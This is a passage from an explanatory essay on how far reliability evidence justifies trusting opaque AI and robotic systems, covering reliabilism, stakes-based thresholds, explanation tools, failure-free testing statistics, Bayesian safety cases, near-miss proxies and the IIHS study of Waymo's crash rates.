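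Baron may still be right. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but thinks they need something besides a test score. Baron wants accuracy across a wide variety of cases, which people can measure without examining the system's inner workings. A careful trial on the children's ward would provide good evidence about that ward, even if nobody can explain how the system works. But without an explanation, the hospital doesn't know how far the result extends, so it has to gather new evidence whenever the building or the patients change.

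Durán uses IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, as an example of a system that is reliable only locally. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. Some of the mismatch might reflect differences in medical practice rather than mistakes. Either way, the American record was a poor guide to how useful the system would be elsewhere.

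A system's record can also go out of date even if the system stays in the same building. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, treats trustworthiness as varying over time and distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. An update can quickly make the two differ. Salay and colleagues' warning about retraining applies here, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adds that even the order of the training examples can affect the final model.

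### The rescue robot and the officer reading its map

Schmidt and Blatt accept that reliability can sometimes justify relying on an opaque system, but they disagree with Durán and Formanek about where to look for it. Their example comes from KIARA, a German research project that adapts existing robots to help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. An operator steers the robot through a building remotely. Learned functions help it recognise objects and open doors, and software maps the radiation. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to these components, and the user cannot see how well each tested their work. A police officer using the robot to investigate a possible bomb laboratory must still decide what to believe about the next room.

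The officer still has to interpret the result on the screen. If it shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. So whether the whole process is reliable can depend on who interprets the result.

The radiation map's limits make this more serious. Its developers designed it for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the source might not be solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, so that the map fails to show them. Suppose the map is right about 98 rooms in 100, and the two it gets wrong are laboratories with a kind of contamination it cannot detect. An officer who trusts every clear reading would form two false beliefs. A trained officer would avoid both by treating clear readings from laboratories as inconclusive.

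Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the reliability that matters for the officer's belief is that of the person and the machine together. The machine's own accuracy still contributes a great deal, and they allow that it may make sense to assess a fully automated machine alone. That exception applies to much of what the delivery robot does, since it brakes without anyone forming a belief about the picture. But a manager still has to judge whether a ward suits the robot, and a nurse whether it is working normally, and both can misread good information. Buijsman (2026) likewise argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that accuracy alone reveals little about final outcomes, because they also depend on the people and organisations around a system. The KIARA case is an illustration, not an experiment, so it doesn't measure how much training improves officers'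 judgements.

When a person and a machine disagree, computational reliabilism seems to imply deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that most experts don't call machine-learning systems superior to human specialists outright. A single ranking may also not be what the officer needs, because the map could be better than she is at locating a solid source but worse at recognising that a laboratory needs different instruments.

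### How the cost of an error changes the evidence needed

A process that is right slightly more often than it is wrong meets the minimum condition for reliability, but nobody would enter a bomb laboratory on that basis. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. In a well-known case they borrow, a driver sees long queues at the bank on a Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, it seems acceptable to say that the driver knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, the driver ought to check the opening hours first, although the memory is just as good. The view that practical stakes can affect what someone knows or is justified in believing is called pragmatic encroachment.

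We can work out the practical side with numbers. Suppose a robot's recognition is wrong 1% of the time, and a check that catches every error costs 5 units. If an error costs 100 units, the expected loss from acting unchecked is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so checking isn't worth the cost. If an error costs 10,000, the expected loss is 100, and the operator should check. More generally, where *p* is the probability of error, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of checking, acting unchecked is better when:

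*pL* < *C*, or equivalently *p* < *C*/*L*

The highest tolerable error rate is therefore 5% when the loss from an error is 100, but 0.05% when the loss is 10,000. The second case also requires stronger evidence, because it has to support a claim of fewer than one error in 2,000 rather than one in 20.

An imperfect check may still be worthwhile. If it catches a share *d* of errors, it is worth doing when *dpL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of an error, *L* is the cost of an error and *C* is the cost of the check. For example, if an error has a 1% chance of occurring and would cost 10,000 units, a quick look that catches only one error in ten saves 10 units on average and costs 5. A moving robot can make this kind of check by slowing down and taking more pictures.

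The threshold also differs between a detector's two kinds of error, since a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, while failing to detect a person may result in a broken hip. The hospital might therefore let the robot act on "person ahead" immediately but require more evidence for "corridor clear". Schmidt and Blatt likewise want separate limits for false positives and false negatives, and want assessors to look at error rates for different social groups.

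Philosophers who reject pragmatic encroachment can say that the driver knows exactly as much in both bank cases but has more reason to double-check in one. The calculation works on either view because it is about what to do, but it doesn't settle whose losses to count. Checking slows the hospital's deliveries, while a visitor suffers the broken hip, so a manager who counts only the hospital's losses will check too little.

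Humphreys also objects that some errors are so egregious that we should stop judging a system reliable if it makes them, however rarely. Durán (2025) responds in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors. Suppose the delivery robot drives straight at a nurse standing in a well-lit corridor. Even if this is its only mistake in a million encounters, the hospital has good reason to stop it and investigate. If engineers trace the mistake to a cracked lens, the earlier record may still be good evidence that robots with sound lenses are reliable. If they can't find the cause, nobody knows where the next such error will happen, so a low average error rate offers little reassurance.

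### Why most people need certifiers

The officer cannot test the radiation map herself, and the people living next door to the laboratory will never see it. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users and bystanders need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against acknowledged standards. Durán and Formanek count expert knowledge as a source of support, but non-experts find it hard to tell which experts to believe. Schmidt and Blatt think people can reasonably trust certifiers when other experts scrutinise them and anyone is free to expose misconduct.

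A certificate for KIARA would have to cover the officer's training as well as the robot. The certifier would also need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the main components and design choices, how the parts interact, what problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary. The construction model helps the certifier work out where errors are likely to come from, though it doesn't explain why the map marked a particular spot. Schmidt and Blatt suggest that certifiers may also need something like clinical trials, since design documents cannot show how well officers and robots work together.

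### What explanations can add, and when they mislead

Explanation tools are meant to identify what a learned system responds to. One tool, LIME, fits a simple model to a complex system's behaviour around a particular case. If a medical system predicts flu, LIME might highlight sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. Durán and Pozzi also describe QII, which measures how much each input influences an output. In one test, a system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income despite $14,000 in capital gains, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in that category. The QII report attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his ethnicity or country of origin, which one might have suspected.

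For the delivery robot, such a tool could suggest which tests to run. If it repeatedly highlights legs, engineers have a reason to test the detector on wheelchair users with blankets over their legs before the robot meets one on a ward. A track record can't provide this warning if the robot has not yet encountered such a person. *Put it to the Test* (2025) similarly argues that explanation methods can contribute to genuine understanding in science, but that their outputs should be testable.

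Testing is necessary because the explanation may be wrong. LIME's simple model only approximates the network, and it might highlight legs when the network was responding to shadows on the floor. Critics therefore call such explanations mere rationalisations. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* replies that they can work like idealised models in science, which help people understand despite leaving things out. That is a good answer to the claim that every simplification is worthless, but a simplification that holds for ordinary pictures may fail for the unusual ones that matter most for safety.

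Durán and Pozzi raise the problem of a regress. If we need an explanatory model to justify trusting the network, we seem to need another to justify trusting the explanatory model, and so on. Engineers can avoid the regress by running an experiment in which they cover the legs in the pictures, leave the shadows, and see whether the detector still finds the people. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes criteria for judging whether explanations are robust.

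An accurate explanation can also mislead people if they take it as evidence that the output is correct. A tool may show that a system classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across, but that doesn't show that the mole is melanoma. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports an argument that doctors are not justified in monitoring a medical AI less closely because it gives explanations that succeed by current standards. Whether explanations actually make people less vigilant is a separate, empirical question. A hospital has better reason to rely on a robot that did well in trials on its wards but gives no explanations than on one that gives clear explanations but has not been tested there, at least on the wards where the trials took place.

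## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

If a hospital's delivery robot has run for six months without injuring anyone, the hospital has good evidence against a high injury rate but little evidence against a low one. A robot that injures someone once a month on average would be very unlikely to go six months without an injury. A robot that injures someone once every ten years on average would have about a 95% chance of doing so, so the six-month record is almost no evidence against that rate.

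### Three divided by the exposure

Suppose that a robot causes serious injuries at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it causes none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To get a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

If a robot operates for *T* hours without injuring anyone, the 95% upper bound on its injury rate is about 3/*T* per hour. At that rate, a clean run of this length would have about a 5% chance of happening, and at any higher rate it would be even less likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works equally well for miles or deliveries. A robot with 3,000 clean hours has shown, with 95% confidence, that it injures people at most about once per 1,000 hours. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7. If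 there has been one injury, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*T*.

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate worse than the bound would have failed the test at least 19 times in 20. It doesn't mean that this robot has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe before the test.

The rule depends on four assumptions. The failure rate must be constant, which it isn't if the brakes wear out. Each hour must be an independent trial, but a thousand trips past the same receptionist provide less evidence than a thousand trips past different people. The system must not change during the run. The test conditions must also represent those in which people will use the system, so daytime trials don't support a claim about dim corridors at night.

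The confidence that failure-free operation gives depends on whether the tests are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what an assessor can claim when test results may be correlated. In some scenarios, a series of tests with no failures gave less confidence than a series with a few. A possible explanation is that a perfect record might come from a safe robot or from a test that keeps repeating the same easy trip.

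A safety claim also needs sufficiently detailed records of failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned movement go ahead. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by missing a danger. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

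### Deaths on the road

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries and crashes are more common, so the same test would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

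The figure of 275 million miles is correct, but even cars safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance of none.

To show that its cars are better than human drivers, not just no worse, a company needs many more miles. Suppose a fleet's death rate is 20% lower. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need about 5 billion miles to show a statistically significant difference, but it would have only an even chance of succeeding at that distance. An 80% chance would require more than 11 billion miles, which would take their hundred cars 518 years. Over those miles we would expect about 99 deaths, compared with 124 at the human rate, so the claim would rest on a difference of 25 deaths. If the fleet were only 5%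 safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

Robotaxi companies now run far more than a hundred cars, so they can drive the required miles sooner, but they still need to drive the same number. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall to better vehicles. The benchmarks for injuries and crashes are also uncertain, because people don't report every injury or crash.

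In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), the safety engineer Phil Koopman argued that safety involves more than net failure rates. One of his examples is risk transfer. If a fleet halved passenger deaths but killed more pedestrians, total deaths could fall even though people who had never chosen to ride became less safe.

### Injuries in the home

Suppose a company wants to sell a home robot that seriously injures someone at most once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, the company needs 30 million hours of operation without a serious injury to support that claim. A thousand robots working ten hours a day accumulate 3.65 million hours a year, so the trial would take about eight years. One serious injury during the trial would raise the requirement to 47 million hours, or 13 years.

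Only hours spent in conditions like those the robot will face in use should count towards the total. Time on the charger is no evidence that a robot can lift hot pans safely, and use in a thousand homes without toddlers is little evidence that it is safe around them. The record is also reliable only if families report injuries, including those they blame on themselves.

The company could finish in a month by using 100,000 robots. But if the robots were much less safe than hoped, and caused one serious injury every 100,000 hours of operation, the fleet would seriously injure about ten people a day. The fastest way to collect the evidence therefore exposes the most people to the robot before anyone has good reason to rely on it.

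### Why testing can't reach extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before robot engineers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

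They also considered two shortcuts. One is to measure how fast a program improves as testers fix bugs and extrapolate from that trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

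The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system acts on the majority vote. If each program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things hard. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted.

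Testing whether versions of a program fail independently can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. Testers could make the same mistake with a robot that has two person detectors if developers trained both on pictures that included no children in costumes, because both detectors might miss such a child.

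In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that testing, reliability trends, redundancy and good engineering practice each support only limited claims about dependability. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these could still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. Society could then keep such a system out of use, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

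In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their earlier message still held, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation than before, but then the main doubt is whether the simulated test and the program that checks the results are correct.

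Testing is still useful for ordinary robots. A hospital can find out within weeks whether its robot bumps into trolleys every day. The home robot's target of one serious injury in 10 million hours is at the edge of what Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, and the flight-control requirement is about a thousand times stricter.

### Starting from what people already know

Bayesian inference takes account of what engineers learned before the trial, which the rule of three ignores. An assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible injury rates, and updates it as hours without an injury accumulate. But the prior must assign a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. A poor choice of prior soon matters little if there are many failures, but if there are none, the result can depend heavily on it.

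Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs he or she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the robot meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. The justified confidence therefore can't be lower than the result, if the statement and the model of failures are right. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others developed the method for conventional safety systems, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars.

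Suppose the claim for the home robot is at most one serious injury in 10 million hours, and the design goal is ten times stricter, at most one in 100 million. Before the trial, the assessor is 90% confident that the robot meets the goal. For a trial with no serious injuries, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the claimed limit, because a robot that only just fails the claim is the hardest to detect.

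The sum then has only two cases. After 8.3 million clean hours:

- A robot at the goal had a 92% chance of such a run, and 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828.
- A robot just over the limit had a 43.6% chance, and 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044.

The assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. A thousand robots can reach 8.3 million hours in just over two years, instead of the eight that the rule of three requires. The result depends strongly on the starting confidence:

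| Confidence before the trial that the robot meets its goal | Clean hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 16 years |
| 50% | 33 million | 9 years |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 2.3 years |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths. If the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, 90% prior confidence that the car meets it lowers the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% prior confidence raises it to 476 million.

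The safety claim therefore depends mostly on the assessor's 90% confidence before the trial, rather than on the trial itself. For the home robot, the assessor needs about 56% prior confidence in a goal ten times stricter than the claim just to do as well as the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be safe. They think strong confidence is most plausible when a simple safety subsystem with no learned parts can prevent accidents. A mechanical limit on the force in the home robot's arm would be an example. Engineers can check it by conventional methods, but it wouldn't stop the robot from leaving the stove on.

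A single serious injury also raises the hours needed from 8.3 million to about 54 million, assuming no such robot could do better than one serious injury in a billion hours. The least favourable prior then puts the 90% probability at that near-perfect rate, where an injury would be very surprising, so the injury counts heavily in favour of the bad case. However long the robot runs without an injury, the assessor's statement can't support a claim stricter than the design goal.

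Another way to shorten the wait is to claim less at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that when an aircraft type enters service, regulators need confidence only in an initial period, such as the first six months with a few aircraft, rather than in every flight it will ever make. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues have developed a version of this approach for self-driving cars. If the home robot injured someone every 100,000 hours, a first stage with 100 robots would injure about two people in six months. The company would have a good chance of discovering the problem before it put 100,000 robots in homes.

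### What an update does to the record

If a robot gets new software every three months, eight years of operation covers about 32 different systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only if it was done on the software version the claim is about. A thousand home robots would then have about 900,000 hours on each version. Even with no injuries, those hours would show only that the injury rate is at most one in 300,000 hours, about 33 times the target rate.

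Counting all the operating hours from before an update assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and Salay and colleagues' warning about retraining shows why that may be false. Discarding all those hours seems wasteful, though, if the update only corrected a spelling mistake on the screen. People rely on the latest version, and a long run of improvements doesn't show that it is at least as safe as the one before. Zhao and colleagues point out that some updates can make things worse even when the general trend is towards safety.

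They therefore also ask the assessor for a level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed in their example above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the company needs no new miles to make the same claim for it. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the case for the old version started with 90% confidence that it met its design goal, while the case for the new one starts with only 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old. If engineers can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

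The same calculation applies when the software stays unchanged but the company widens the domain, for instance by moving into a second city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a change of season. A car has driven through autumn and winter, when 14% of driving scenarios were adverse, and now faces spring and summer, when 9% are. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season provide about as much evidence as 120 from the new one. More driving in the old season adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the new season is more dangerous.

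That was a move to easier conditions. A robot that moves from a main building to a children's ward may face harder ones, in which case the hospital has no basis for the "no worse" assumption. Software updates are even harder to compare than seasons, because weather records show how often it rains, but there is no equally simple way to tell which people a retrained detector has started to miss. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work.

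The old record is most useful for whatever has stayed the same. If an unchanged force limiter has prevented injuries under ten versions of the software, that is some reason to expect it to prevent them under the eleventh. Zhao and colleagues caution that a new version may make different mistakes and so place new demands on the safety subsystem.

### Whether near misses can stand in for injuries

When serious injuries are too rare to count, researchers can count a more common event, such as hard braking. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking with crashes on roads in California and Virginia, using braking data from cars running Google's Android Auto and up to ten years of police-reported crashes. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as reported crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking also tended to have more crashes,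 even after the researchers accounted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. At one Californian motorway junction with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average motorway in the state.

That is good evidence that hard braking can help a highway department find dangerous junctions. Using it to estimate the number of crashes is harder. The coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so a conversion that worked in one state would be badly wrong in the other. Li and colleagues also cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes, which are that both should have similar causes and that they should rise and fall together. Their results bear mostly on the second condition, and they concern roads used by human drivers.

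A robot that makes fewer hard stops isn't necessarily safer. When a delivery robot's detector misses a man tying his shoe, the robot doesn't brake, so the most dangerous kind of error leaves no braking event in the log. A more cautious version might brake more often and hurt fewer people. If the supplier rewards its engineers for reducing hard stops, they may make the robot more dangerous while making its ride smoother.

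Measures of distance and timing avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the robot noticing anyone. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a robot and a visitor are two metres apart and the gap is closing at one metre per second, the time to collision is two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure of this kind is valid everywhere. Simple time to collision suits one car following another, while post-encroachment time suits crossing paths but is available only after the event. Unstable tracking can make either measure unreliable, even if the sensors do well on standard detection tests.

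Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate the chance of a collision from near misses, because a count of near misses doesn't give that chance by itself. They fit a curve to the closest encounters on record and extend it to the point where the gap reaches zero. This uses much more of the data than waiting for crashes does, but it assumes that collisions follow the same pattern as near misses. A collision with someone the robot never detected may not fit that pattern, in which case the curve would not account for it.

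Takeovers by human safety drivers have similar faults. Zhao and colleagues note that drivers sometimes intervene when there is no danger and sometimes miss danger that passes by luck. As a car improves, its driver may become less attentive or more trusting, so takeovers can fall faster than the risk does. Zhao and colleagues still value near misses for finding flaws before anyone is hurt and for seeing how far a system with no accidents yet is from its target. If a home robot keeps swinging a hot pan within centimetres of a child, the company needn't wait for 30 million hours to know it should stop the trial. A month with no such incident is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, since it may mean only that no child came into the kitchen.

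## What the robotaxi crash record shows

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven far enough for researchers to count their crashes directly instead of estimating them from near misses. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a detailed count from outside the company, found that from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Their count is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

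### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 almost any contact counted. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about such things, so a comparison of these reports with police records would be unfair to the robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues narrowed the reports down in four steps:

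1. They took 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description. That left 736.
3. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. If an airbag had gone off, the answer was yes. If someone had complained of pain but then left the scene, it was probably no. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.
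4. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Police records for the same areas and years list 900,509 crash involvements over about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The interval accounts for chance, but not for mistakes in the coding or a poor choice of comparison.

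An "involvement" is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is the right unit because a robotaxi's record also includes every crash the car is in. Waymo points out that an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Counting human crashes per mile, instead of crashed vehicles per mile, therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

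### Differences between cities and types of crash

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its standard confidence interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate, which is too wide to show whether Waymo's crash rate there is higher or lower than the human rate. For San Francisco, which had 25 crashes, the interval runs from 58% to 4% below the human rate.

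More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crashed most often, but this didn't distort the overall figure. Waymo's crash rate is still 67% lower than the human rate if we weight each city's human rate by the miles Waymo drove there.

The results for different types of crash also vary in how much they can support:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
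|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car runs into the back of another | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the Waymo car | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

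Teoh and colleagues found no sign that robotaxis are hit from behind more often than human drivers, though the uncertainty interval just includes an equal rate. People sometimes suspect that robotaxis brake oddly and get hit as a result. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. The car was standing still in 28 of the 64.

We can conclude very little from the study about the risk to people outside cars. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles, and we would expect about 2.5 at the human rate. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from well under half the human rate to more than three times the human rate.

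### Whether the comparison is fair

Teoh and colleagues say that the subjective coding may be the study's main limitation. To check the coding, they looked at how often the federal record mentioned police involvement. It did for 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". The coding therefore tracks police involvement, but imperfectly.

The exact figure of 68% depends on the coding, but the conclusion that Waymo's rate was lower probably doesn't. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. 308 driverless Waymo incidents were rejected as too minor, and the difference would disappear only if 139 of these, or 45%, were rejected wrongly. If 16% were rejected wrongly, which is the share with police involvement, Waymo's rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate. If we count only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes coded "yes",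 it would be 88% lower.

Human underreporting is a weaker objection, because correcting for it would mostly favour Waymo. People fail to report over half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking what a person would report, not what the law requires, but they added nothing to the human count. If drivers fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would report, the true human rate is higher than 4.06 and Waymo's advantage is larger than the study found.

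Empty cars are a more serious problem. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to hurt. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes and acknowledges that this is partly why, though it adds that having fewer people at risk may still be a real benefit to the public. A rough correction is possible if we count crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes on both sides, which makes the reduction 75%. On that basis, the reduction would have been about 66% if Waymo's empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, so empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries but not most of it.

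Robotaxis also add traffic by driving empty. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. That is 1.9 miles driven for each passenger mile. Someone who switches from driving to robotaxis therefore replaces each mile they drove with 1.9 robotaxi miles. On the study's overall figures, crashes would then fall by about 40%, not 68%, and on its San Francisco figures they would rise by about 24%. The comparison is more favorable to robotaxis if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, since taxis also drive around empty, and less favorable if the passenger would have taken the bus.

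Whether robotaxis increase the total number of crashes depends partly on how much human driving they replace. If they replaced none, every mile they drove would add some crashes. If they replaced all of it, at an 80% lower crash rate, total mileage would have to grow fivefold before crashes rose. Waymo is therefore mistaken in arguing that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total driving by over 80%.

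Waymo's crashes also happened on different kinds of road from the human crashes. Its driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. But 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None was on a road with a limit above 45, compared with 20% of the human crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't correct for this difference. They say the wider urban area is still a reasonable comparison, because people drive all over it. For crashes of all kinds, the bias could favour either Waymo or human drivers, since slow city streets are often crowded. For deaths and serious injuries, it probably favours Waymo.

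Finally, the human drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues answer that how people actually drive and how well a person could drive are both legitimate questions, and that they studied the first. Researchers can't easily answer the second from crash records because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. To match Waymo's rate, a careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average one, which some may well do. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis have reduced crashes so far, but a parent choosing between a robotaxi and a sober friend's car needs a comparison with careful drivers.

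### Waymo's later figures and the insurance claims

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports figures that Waymo released in September 2026, covering 271 million driverless miles through the end of June. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 183 instead of 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 instead of 58. Its cars injured cyclists in 9 crashes, compared with an expected 65, and pedestrians in 7, compared with an expected 93. In Austin, after 21 million miles, they had 84% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS study's doubtful results for cyclists and Austin therefore seem to be due to small samples.

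These results depend on a different human benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported, but the same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' rate only to about 1.9. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the county and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks nearly agree after the same adjustment for unreported crashes.

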